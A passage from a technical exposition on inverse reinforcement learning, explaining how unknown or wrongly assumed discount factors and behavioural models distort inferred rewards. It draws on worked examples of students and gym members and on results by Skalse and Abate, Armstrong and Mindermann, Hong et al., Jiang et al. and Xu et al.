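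Econometricians often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, for instance that playing is worth 0. For any given γ, this determines V and therefore all the other rewards, but it does not determine γ itself, so the observer still has one reward function for every discount factor. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if the assumed reward is wrong, the other rewards are wrong as well, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Identifying γ requires either further restrictions on the rewards or observations from a different environment.

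### Potential shaping

Even if the observer knows γ, the function V is still unknown. Replacing V with V − Φ, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state, changes the reward in the formula by

γ × E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(state).

Adding a term of this form to a reward function is called potential shaping, and Φ is called the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Along any path, the discounted sum of the added terms is

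γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

If the potential is 0 where the process ends, or if the process never ends, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

Suppose the student's true rewards are −8 for studying and 10 for being prepared, and the observer knows only that the student has γ = 0.9. Let the potential be 10 for being prepared and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for studying and subtracts 10 from the reward for being prepared, so the rewards become 1 and 0. A student with these new rewards would enjoy studying and get nothing from it later, but would behave exactly as before. So even knowing γ, the observer cannot tell whether the student studies for pleasure or for the exam.

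The set of rewards the observer cannot tell apart depends on γ, because γ appears in the shaping term. At γ = 0.9, rewards of −8 and 10 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 0. At γ = 0.5, studying is worth −8 + 5 = −3 under the first pair and 1 under the second, so the student would study 5% of the time under the first and 73% under the second. The first pair is now equivalent to pairs such as −3 and 0. An observer who assumes the wrong γ therefore chooses from the wrong set of reward functions.

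If γ is known and the environment stays the same, this ambiguity does no harm, because all the reward functions in the set lead to the same optimal behaviour. An adviser could use any of them to tell the student what to do on an ordinary evening.

A wrongly inferred reward can do harm if the environment changes, as with the self-driving car in the first section. If the school cancels the exam, an adviser who has inferred that studying is worth 1 in itself will recommend more studying, even though its true reward is −8.

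This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which holds in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In their version, the extra 9 is given for becoming prepared by studying and disappears if studying no longer has that effect, whereas in the adviser's version it is given for studying itself. An observer cannot tell the two versions apart as long as studying always leads to being prepared.

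### What naive and sophisticated behaviour reveals

Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer can learn from people who do not discount exponentially, assuming the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how those people discount. They also apply the softmax formula to naive and sophisticated agents, using the Q-values each type would calculate from what it expects to do later.

Their Theorems 6 and 7 show that potential shaping has a counterpart for each type. Two reward functions produce the same naive behaviour if and only if, in each state, switching from one to the other shifts the naive Q-values of all actions by the same amount. The same holds for sophisticated behaviour and sophisticated Q-values. For any potential, some reward function shifts the Q-values by that potential, so the observer again cannot determine one number for every state.

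In the gym example, the rewards were −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. With k = 1 and α = 1, a naive agent's Q-value for buying is 1, so it buys a membership 73% of the time. After paying, its Q-value for exercising is −1, so it exercises 27% of the time. A second agent has rewards of 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefit. It likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and does not care about being fit. Its Q-values are also 1 for buying and −1 for exercising, so it behaves identically.

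A sophisticated agent with the original rewards buys only 27% of the time, because it expects to go home after paying. It would do the same if the rewards were −1, −1 and 0.

| Agent (k = 1, α = 1) | Buys | Exercises after paying | Rewards for buying, exercising and the benefit | Best plan at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 73% | 27% | −1, −16, 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Naive | 73% | 27% | 1, −1, 0 | Buy and go home |
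| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% | −1, −16, 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% | −1, −1, 0 | Go home without buying |

The ambiguity matters more here, as the last column shows. An adviser might want to know what would be best for the member if they discounted exponentially at γ = 0.9. The same behaviour supports opposite answers, even though the adviser knows the member's k.

These counterparts of shaping have no simple formula like the exponential one. With exponential discounting, an observer can offset a cut of 10 in the benefit by raising the reward for exercising by 10γ, and nothing earlier has to change. For the naive agent with k = 1, raising the reward for exercising by 5 offsets the same cut once the agent has paid. But before it pays, the two changes are together worth 5/2 − 10/3 = −0.83 to it, so the reward for buying also has to rise by 0.83. In general, the observer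 has to work backwards from the end of the process through every state.

Skalse and Abate give no matching result for resolute agents. A resolute agent's Q-values depend on how much time has passed since the start, but a reward function does not, so some shifts in the Q-values may not correspond to any reward function.

### Why the best policy under another discount function remains unknown

The problem in the gym example is general. Skalse and Abate prove two results about an observer who watches a person with one discount function and wants to predict behaviour, or find the best policy, under a different one. Both results cover resolute, naive and sophisticated agents.

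Theorem 8 shows that for any two discount functions that differ at some delay within the longest possible process, there is an environment in which the observer cannot work out the answer. The proof uses a fork, where one option ends the process and the other leads down a long path. Suppose the person is a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, and we add 1 to the immediate reward for the first option and 10 to a reward nine steps along the path. The person gives the delayed 10 a weight of 1/10, so both options improve by 1 and the person's behaviour stays the same. At γ = 0.9, the delayed 10 is worth 3.9, so the path gains more. Adding or subtracting large enough multiples of these amounts can therefore make either option the best at γ = 0.9 without changing the person's behaviour.

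Such environments are common if the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. Theorem 9 shows that the result then holds in every "non-trivial" environment, meaning one with at least one controllable state. A state is controllable if it is not the end of the process and its chance of coming next depends on what the agent does. In the gym example, having paid is a controllable state because the agent reaches it only by buying. Choosing lunch from a canteen menu is trivial if today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options. Discounting makes no difference to behaviour there, so it can't be confused with reward.

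The proof of Theorem 9 adds a bonus for entering a controllable state and cancels it with a penalty when the agent leaves. With k = 1, a bonus of 12 for buying a membership balances a penalty of 24 on whatever the member does next. At γ = 0.9, the penalty counts for 21.6, so the two changes lower the value of buying by 9.6. Buying and exercising was worth 8.9 before, so the best policy is now to go home, although the member's behaviour has not changed.

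For exponential discounters, Theorem 9 shows that the student's case is typical. In any non-trivial environment, some rewards that are indistinguishable at γ = 0.9 lead to different behaviour at γ = 0.5. The theorem also applies to a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, who gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.45. Even an observer who knew β and δ exactly could not work out from this person's behaviour alone what they would do without present bias.

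Theorem 9 does not cover a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5, because both give a reward one step away a weight of 1/2. They differ at two steps, where the weights are 1/3 and 1/4 respectively, so Theorem 8 still applies if the process can last that long.

Both theorems hold only for episodic environments, which have a fixed limit on their length and are the kind Skalse and Abate mostly study. In these environments an agent can never return to a state it has left, and the proof of Theorem 9 relies on this. The theorems therefore cover a gym member with a one-year contract, if we treat each day of the contract as a separate state, but not a member who can go every day indefinitely.

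A more important limitation is that the theorems establish only that a misleading reward function exists, and it may be one that nobody would believe. Few people would get a reward of 11 from signing a gym contract and then a penalty of 24 for going home. An observer who knows that going home is neither pleasant nor unpleasant can rule out that explanation, but this knowledge does not come from watching the member.

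### Whether simplicity can separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who must also infer the behavioural model cannot rule out strange reward functions by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do. They call this model the "planner", and it includes the discount function along with every other bias and limitation. They assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could produce that behaviour.

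Without restrictions on the planner, any reward function fits a person's behaviour. For example, the planner could have the person study every evening whatever the rewards are. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because such a planner can fit the behaviour there too. The stakes could be high for a machine that acts on someone's behalf. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

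Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They identify three pairs that fit any behaviour but reveal nothing about what the person wants:

- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
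- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The second pair is the myopic explanation of the student, with γ = 0. This explanation is never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind, even for a long record in which someone studies, saves money and goes to the dentist. Instead of listing each of these as a separate pleasure, a program can use the far-sighted explanation to work out what the person will do and then label the result as pleasant, which takes only a few more lines.

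If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so does the opposite reward function with a planner that first changes the sign of every reward. For example, the same behaviour could come from a person who wants to be fit and pursues it fairly well, or from a person who wants to be unfit and fails at it just as consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the two explanations have nearly the same length when written in any reasonable programming language.

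They also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider sensible is much longer than the shortest one. Their reasons are that human biases are complicated, that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive someone's preferences from their behaviour. None of this shows that a shorter explanation exists. Human behaviour is complicated, so the sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest one that produces this behaviour.

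If the correct explanation were the shortest, a preference for simplicity might identify it. Such a preference usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length, so an explanation that needs ten more bits would start out about a thousand times less likely. But a ten-bit difference can easily depend on the programming language, which would be an unwise basis for deciding whether someone wants to be fit. The proofs therefore show that simplicity offers little protection against a wrong explanation, not that it would choose one.

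Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a small number of assumptions would be enough to infer the rest of a person's preferences from data. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The assumptions need not be exactly true to be useful, but errors in them can affect the result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no realistic behavioural model will be completely free of error.

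If the observer assumes that the student discounts exponentially and follows the softmax formula with α = 1, this rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the one that minimises them, but not the myopic planner, which is an exponential discounter with γ = 0. If the observer also learns, perhaps by asking, that an evening of studying has a reward of −8 compared with playing, that rules out γ = 0, because a myopic student would then almost never study. As in the gym example, the observer still knows only the product of γ and the benefit, which here is 9. To separate the two, the observer would also need to know how much the student cares about the exam.

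## How a wrongly assumed horizon distorts inferred rewards

Behaviour seldom reveals someone's discount factor, so an observer inferring their rewards usually has to assume one. The observer will underestimate how much the person values distant rewards if the assumed horizon is too long, and overestimate it if the horizon is too short.

In the earlier choice between a reward of 2 after one step and a reward of 10 after ten steps, an agent with γ = 0.8 takes the 2. Suppose an observer sees this choice, does not know the size of either reward, and assumes γ = 0.99. An agent with that discount factor would take the early reward only if it were at least 0.99^9 ≈ 0.91 times as large as the late one. The observer therefore concludes that the early reward is nearly as large as the late one, or larger, when it is a fifth of the size.

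Now suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 waits for the reward of 10, and the observer assumes γ = 0.8. The observer concludes that the late reward is worth at least 1/0.8^9 = 7.45 times as much as the early one, but the true ratio is 5.

A wrong assumption about the discount factor can still lead to a true conclusion. If an agent with γ = 0.9 waits for the late reward, an observer who assumes γ = 0.99 correctly concludes that the late reward is at least 1.09 times as large as the early one, but this lower bound gives little information about the rewards.

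When the agent's choices are noisy, the observer can estimate a reward instead of only finding a limit on it, but any error in γ then affects the estimate. Suppose the observer knows that the early reward is 2 and that α = 1, and counts how often the agent waits. The table shows the late reward the observer would infer, whose true value is 10 in every case.

| Agent's true γ | How often it waits | Inferred late reward, assuming γ = 0.8 | Assuming γ = 0.9 | Assuming γ = 0.99 |
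|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 31 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 81 | 25 | 10 |

The error in the inferred rewards grows with the delay between them. If an agent is indifferent between two rewards that are g steps apart, an observer who assumes γ′ instead of γ gets their ratio wrong by a factor of (γ′/γ)^g. Mistaking a discount factor of 0.98 for 0.99 changes the ratio by 10% over nine steps, but by a factor of 2.5 over ninety.

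A machine that plans with the same wrong discount factor it used to infer the rewards can still copy the agent, because the two errors cancel. If it assumes γ = 0.99 for the agent with γ = 0.8, it infers a value of 1.6 for the late reward of 10 and takes the 2, as the agent usually does. The copying can fail when the delays change. If both rewards are one step away, any agent that gives the next step some weight would prefer the 10, but the machine still takes the 2.

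The opposite error makes a machine overvalue the late reward. If it assumes that the agent with γ = 0.99 has γ = 0.8, it infers that the reward is worth 81. It would then accept an immediate penalty of 50 to get that reward on the next step, which leaves the agent about 40 worse off.

### Means mistaken for ends

An assumed horizon that is too short also makes useful steps look like pleasures. The previous section gave a formula for the reward that an observer infers from choice probabilities, a discount factor and the values V of the states. If the observer uses the true values but assumes γ′ instead of γ, the formula gives

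inferred reward = true reward + (γ − γ′) × E[V(next state)].

When γ′ is too low, the observer adds part of the next state's value to the reward for getting there, so the far-sighted student in the previous section, who dislikes studying, seems to enjoy it if the observer assumes γ′ = 0. When γ′ is too high, the observer subtracts part of that value, and useful steps look more unpleasant than they are.

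*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she chose them for her health.

In a common method of reward learning, people compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, so its assumed horizon ends where the clip does. But people may also consider what each clip leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do, and each pair of clips shows a single step from the same starting state, the learned reward for a state is its value plus a constant, given unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

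To show how damaging this can be, they use an example with three states, which we can picture as work, packing and a holiday. Suppose a day at work has a reward of 0 and leads to time off with probability 1/15. The person then spends a day packing (reward −1) and a day on holiday (reward 20) before returning to work. The cycle takes 17 days on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 a day.

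A day of packing is worth 16.8 more than a day at work, and a day on holiday 18.9 more, when later rewards are included. A learner that mistakes these values for immediate rewards therefore rates packing almost as highly as the holiday. A machine that maximises this learned reward in the long run keeps the person packing forever, because that appears to yield 16.8 a day, compared with 2.1 for going on holiday and returning to work. Packing forever actually yields −1 a day, the worst possible result.

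With these numbers, the machine makes the same mistake even if the learned reward is only 13% value and 87% true reward. The machine receives the learned reward for packing again every day. Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching useful states, but it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves, so staying brings no gain.

The harm in this example depends on the person rarely being able to go on holiday but being able to pack as often as they like. If they could pack only once for each holiday, the machine would send them on holiday as it should. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in more realistic environments with these two features, but they prove the result only for this example.

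### Reading a hyperbolic gym member as an exponential discounter

So far, the observer has assumed the wrong γ for an agent that discounts exponentially. A different error arises when the agent discounts hyperbolically. The naive gym member has k = 1 and rewards of −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. This agent buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising.

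An exponential discounter who would go home after paying would foresee doing so when deciding whether to buy. An observer who assumes exponential discounting, with any γ, must therefore conclude that the member bought the membership for its own sake, so the reward for buying cannot be negative.

The same happens with noisy choices. At α = 1, the naive member buys 73% of the time and, after buying, exercises 27% of the time. Exercising must then be worth 1 less than going home, which is worth 0, and buying must be worth 1. Since the best option after buying is worth 0, the reward for buying itself must be 1.

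If the observer knows that paying the fee has a reward of −1, no exponential discounter fits the behaviour. For any γ, the model predicts that someone who exercises only 27% of the time after paying will buy only 27% of the time, so the observer has to attribute most of the purchases to chance.

In the previous section, even an observer who knew the member's k could not rule out a reward of 1 for buying, but the true rewards were still among the possibilities. An observer who assumes exponential discounting rules out the true rewards, because with them only γ = 0.5 explains how often the member exercises, and an agent with γ = 0.5 would rarely buy.

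A patient machine that acted on the inferred rewards would sign the member up and never send them to exercise. If the town had five gyms, it would sign them up for all five. If it acted on the true rewards with γ = 0.9, it would buy one membership and make sure the member used it, which is worth 8.9.

A sophisticated member goes home without buying, which misleads the observer in another way. An observer who knows the fee and the effort and assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the benefit is worth at most 19. The same member would accept a membership with a penalty of 2 for staying away, because the penalty would make them exercise. Adding a penalty can never make a contract more attractive to an exponential discounter, so the observer must infer that the member likes the penalty or made a mistake.

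Skalse and Abate leave the general effect of assuming the wrong kind of discount function to future work. Their theorems about wrong assumptions concern agents that discount exponentially, but with a different γ from the one assumed.

### How a tiny error in γ can reverse a preference

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask only whether an inferred reward function is equivalent to the true one, for example because it ranks all policies in the same order. This standard treats small and large errors alike, so it can't show whether a nearly correct γ leads to nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how large the error is.

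Comparing the rewards number by number would be misleading. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, while two reward functions with tiny, opposite rewards are numerically close but recommend opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate first remove the differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies:

1. They consider all reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping, or by how they spread an action's reward over its possible results without changing the average. From these they pick the one whose squared rewards have the smallest sum.
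2. They divide it by the square root of that sum, so that the overall size of the rewards no longer matters.
3. They do the same for the second reward function and take half the distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also guarantees that an agent optimising one of them loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst possible results under the other.

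Their Theorem 4 applies to any behavioural model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, which includes softmax choice with exponential discounting. If the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, the model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for any discount factor used to measure the distance.

A reward function that values all policies equally is exactly 0.5 away from every reward function that does not. So the theorem allows an observer with a slightly wrong γ no better guarantee than one who ignores the behaviour and assumes that the person is indifferent. (Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their definition, exactly orthogonal ones are 0.71 apart.)

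Suppose two students have a discount factor of γ = 0.90. The first gets 900 from studying and −1,000 from the exam that follows. The second gets −900 from studying and 1,000 from the exam. Studying is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0 to the first student and −900 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 0 to the second, so both study half the time. At γ = 0.91, studying would be worth −10 under the first student's rewards and 10 under the second's.

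An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 sees the same behaviour from both students and so infers the same rewards for both. The students' true reward functions are 1 apart when measured at 0.91, so the inferred one must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. If the observer assumed 0.901, studying would be worth −1 to one student and 1 to the other, instead of −10 and 10, but the two rankings would still be opposite because the large rewards cancel at only one discount factor.

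The error can also appear when a machine plans with the student's true γ. In the earlier example, the student has γ = 0.90 and rewards of −8 and 10, so studying is worth 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 could infer rewards of −909 and 1,000, because −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 is also 1. At γ = 0.90, these rewards make studying worth −9, so the machine would tell the student never to study.

The harm here depends on which fitting reward function the observer chooses. Rewards of −8.1 and 10 also fit, and they make studying worth 0.9 at the true γ, which is nearly right. The myopic explanation fits at every γ, so it gives exactly the right answer unless the school cancels the exam.

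### Why a wrong precision matters less

Softmax probabilities depend only on the product of α and the Q-values, so an observer who assumes α = 2 when it is 1 infers rewards half as large as the true ones. Halving the rewards does not change any ranking, so the distance from the true reward function is 0. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a demonstrator with a different precision as one with rescaled rewards. Its method does not cover demonstrators who never choose at random.

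A wrong α can still distort the result if the observer knows one of the rewards. Suppose the observer knows that studying has a reward of −8 and that γ = 0.9, but assumes α = 2. Studying then appears to be worth 0.5 overall instead of 1, so the inferred benefit is 8.5/0.9 = 9.4 instead of 10. The known reward stays fixed while the inferred one shrinks, so their ratio changes.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

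Theorem 4 is a worst-case result over all possible reward functions. The reversals above need rewards of about 1,000 that almost exactly cancel, and few people would feel that strongly about an evening's study yet be nearly indifferent overall.

Limiting the size of the rewards makes the problem much smaller. Suppose the observer knows that the exam is worth between −20 and 20 to the student. An error of 0.01 in γ can then change the value of studying by at most 0.2, which is too little to reverse a preference of 1. But an error of 0.19, such as assuming 0.99 instead of 0.8, can change the value by up to 3.8, which could reverse that preference.

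This protection weakens in longer tasks, because many later rewards can add up. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 at every step is worth 2,000, and an error of 0.01 in γ changes the value of the step that leads to those rewards by at least 20. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their result, but warn that the restriction must not exclude the true rewards.

Their standard is also very strict. They prove that even an observer with the correct γ can't guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed choice probabilities may contain an error, however small. This applies to every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. Suppose studying is worth 0.01 to one student and −0.01 to another. The first studies 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an observer could easily confuse them. The observer would then be wrong by the maximum distance of 1, because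 the distance measures the loss only as a share of what is at stake. Yet either student would lose almost nothing by following the resulting bad advice.

Skalse and Abate take their results as a reason to use IRL cautiously and check inferred rewards carefully. That seems right, but a guarantee's failure in the worst case is weak evidence of how large the error usually is.

### Conditions that keep the error small

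Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They assume that the reward function has one or more unknown parameters and that the observer picks the values that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the behavioural model by its KL divergence from the person's true policy. This divergence is 0 if the two give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more.

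Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an observer can infer very wrong parameters even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who follows the model except at the exact actions the observer happens to record, which that person takes with much higher probability than the model predicts. They consider such a person unlikely, and it's hard to think of a real bias that works this way.

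Their positive result needs two conditions. One set of parameters must fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of the parameters, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, this means that as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. The average squared error in the parameters is then at most

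(2/c) × KL divergence.

If the only mistake is to assume γ′ instead of γ, the KL divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × Rmax × |γ − γ′| / ((1−γ)(1−γ′)),

where Rmax is the largest possible size of a reward. The fraction is the difference between the two effective horizons, which also appeared in the bound on the loss from short-sighted planning. As the assumed γ approaches the true one, the bound on the error falls to zero.

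The bound is, however, a very loose estimate of the actual error. For the student with γ = 0.90, rewards of −8 and 10, and an observer who assumes 0.91, it allows a divergence of 44, while the actual divergence is about 0.001. If the observer knows that studying has a reward of −8, they infer a benefit of 9/0.91 ≈ 9.89 instead of 10, an error of about 1%.

The student example also shows why this result does not contradict Theorem 4. If the benefit is the only unknown, there is one best answer, and the concavity condition holds over any limited range of benefits. If the reward for studying is also unknown, many pairs of rewards fit equally well, so c is zero and the bound disappears. Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate rely on, and say they treat it as a separate problem.

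The concavity condition can also fail by itself. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where moving up from the centre is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Frequent upward moves could therefore indicate a low reward or a high one.

A test on three larger grids measured the effect of assuming the wrong discount factor γ. A simulated person could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer square with a reward of 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer assumed γ = 0.98, but the simulated person's γ was lower. The error in the inferred reward for the goal grew with the divergence between the model and the behaviour, but less than proportionally, and small divergences caused only small errors. But the observer considered only rewards between 1 and 4 for the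 goal, so the estimate could never be wrong by more than 2.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the observer's model came closer to how people played. This is encouraging evidence about human mistakes in general, but the players' main mistake was about physics, not how they weighed the future.

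Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a single best-fitting reward function, and that a small error in the parameters can still reverse the ranking of policies. The first objection is more serious for an observer with the wrong γ. In Hong and colleagues' grids, the observer knew every reward except one, but someone inferring a person's goals from daily life may know hardly any.

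## When a shorter assumed horizon improves predictions from limited data

An observer with little data may predict someone's actions better by assuming a lower discount factor than the true one, even if they know the true one exactly. The wrong γ distorts the inferred rewards, but it also shortens the assumed horizon, and a long horizon can magnify the other errors that come from having little data.

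### Planning with an estimated model

The same effect occurs in ordinary planning, where the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate how the world works. Planning with too low a discount factor can help when the model is estimated, but never when the model is accurate, as in the bounds of Jiang, Singh and Tewari.

Suppose an agent chooses once between actions A and B. A gives an immediate reward of 1 and B gives none. Either action then leads to a good state, with a reward of 1 at every later step, or to a bad state with no rewards. Both actions have a 50% chance of reaching the good state, so A's expected total reward is higher by 1. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and has only a record of ten trials of each action.

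At γ = 0.99, the good state adds 99 to an action's value. If B reached it at least once more than A in the ten trials, B looks better by at least 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, and the agent takes B. This happens 41% of the time. An agent that plans with γ = 0.5 adds only 1 for the good state, so no outcome of the trials could make B look better. It always chooses correctly, even if we judge the result at γ = 0.99.

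Suppose B really reaches the good state more often, with probability 0.6 compared with 0.4 for A. B is then better by 18.8. The agent that plans with γ = 0.5 still makes the mistake of taking A every time, while the agent with γ = 0.99 makes it only 24% of the time. So a low γ helps when the long-run differences in the data are mostly due to chance, and hurts when they are mostly real.

Jiang and colleagues (2015) describe picking a policy that only looks good by luck as overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in a small sample. Fewer policies can be optimal when the discount factor γ is low, so a planner with a low γ has fewer chances to make this mistake.

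They also prove a bound on the loss. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon used for planning and h₀ the true one. If the agent has tried every action n times in every state, its loss is, with high probability, at most

Rmax × (h₀ − h + 2ch²), where c = √(ln(2 × states × actions × policies / p) / 2n).

Here "policies" is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and p is the chance that the bound fails. The term h₀ − h is the loss from planning with too low a discount factor, which shrinks as γ rises. The term 2ch² is the loss from using an estimated model, which grows with γ. The h² appears because values, and therefore errors in estimating them, can be as large as h × Rmax, and these errors accumulate over h steps.

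If we treat c as fixed, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4c). The table gives the result for ten states, two actions, a true γ of 0.99 and p = 0.05, counting all 1,024 policies.

| Trials of each action in each state | γ that minimises the bound | Largest loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 98.5 × Rmax |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 95.2 × Rmax |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 84.8 × Rmax |

More data favours a longer horizon. But the bound guarantees almost nothing at realistic sample sizes, because no policy can lose more than 100 × Rmax anyway. It is useful for showing the direction of the effect, but not for choosing γ.

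In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and set the true γ to 0.99. The agent learned each world from 5 to 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. As the planning γ rose from 0, the agent's average loss fell and then rose again. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and increased with the amount of data. Choosing γ by the bound would have given γ = 0 for so few records.

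Those figures probably don't carry over to many real problems. Each action in these worlds led to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice faded within a few steps and the agent lost little by ignoring the distant future. In a world where rewards lie at the end of long paths, planning with γ = 0.5 could work very badly.

Since the best γ depends on the problem and the amount of data, Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. The agent sets aside part of its data, plans from the rest with several discount factors, and keeps the one whose policy does best in a model built from the data it set aside. In their tests this came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size, although no single γ was best at all of them. They warn that the method can overrate myopic policies, because a model built from a small sample tends to contain less randomness than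 the real world.

A limit on planning depth can have the same benefit. Jiang and colleagues tested a search program that uses an accurate model to simulate possible futures. An intermediate depth gave the best results, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around it. This approach learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

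### The same trade-off when the rewards are unknown

Xu and colleagues ask whether a shorter horizon also helps in IRL, where the person or machine being watched is called the "expert". In their setup, the expert always takes the best action for its true reward function and discount factor γ₀. The observer knows exactly how the world works but not what the expert wants. It sees the expert's actions in N of the states, infers a reward function using an assumed γ, and predicts the expert's actions in every state.

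A low γ could help by confining the effect of a wrongly inferred goal to the squares near it. Suppose the expert is on a grid with a goal worth 1, and the observer, having seen only a few moves, mistakenly infers a second goal worth 1.2. Consider a square that is two steps from the real goal and six from the imaginary one. At γ = 0.99 the two goals are worth 0.98 and 1.13 from there, so the observer wrongly predicts that the expert will head for the imaginary one. At γ = 0.8 they are worth 0.64 and 0.31, so the observer correctly predicts that the expert will head for the real one.

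Assuming a shorter horizon can also cause mistakes. If the distant goal were real and worth 2, an expert with γ = 0.99 would head for it, but an observer who assumed γ = 0.8 would predict the nearer goal, because its discounted value would be 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the distant one.

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 has the same form as the bound for planning. The expert's loss of value if it followed the predicted policy is at most

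Rmax × (h₀ − h + 2ch²), where c = √(ln(states × policies / 2p) / 2N).

As γ rises towards γ₀, the term h₀ − h falls to zero, while 2ch² grows because errors in the inferred rewards accumulate over a longer horizon and because more policies could be optimal. The bound may therefore be lowest at an intermediate γ.

The h₀ − h term probably overstates the error that a short horizon causes in IRL. It measures the error from planning for the true rewards with too low a discount factor. When an observer also infers the rewards with that discount factor, the inference and planning errors can cancel, and can do so completely if the observer has seen the expert act in every state.

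The proof also has problems. It shows that some reward function that fits the demonstrations is close to the true one, but an IRL algorithm may choose a different one, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In the revised proof, the bound on the error grows as √N, whereas the theorem needs it to shrink as 1/√N. Xu and colleagues reply that errors above the bound become less likely as N grows, but the formula already holds that probability fixed. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect a trade-off, and the evidence for one comes mainly from the experiments.

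### What the count of policies assumes

The overfitting argument depends on a low γ reducing the number of policies that could be optimal. This follows directly in planning, because the agent knows the rewards. But in IRL the rewards are unknown, and every policy is optimal for some reward function at every γ, even at γ = 0, where the agent considers only immediate reward.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that one fixed action in each state has the highest immediate reward, and that every reward function under consideration agrees on which action it is. Only one policy can then be optimal at γ = 0. As γ approaches 1, the number rises to at least

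(actions − 1)^(states − 1) × states,

under mild conditions. For 100 states and nine actions this is about 10^91, out of 10^95 possible policies.

The assumption is strong, because an observer who knew the best immediate action in every state would already know a good deal about the rewards. In the student example, the observer would know whether an evening of studying is more pleasant than an evening of games, which is much of what they want to find out.

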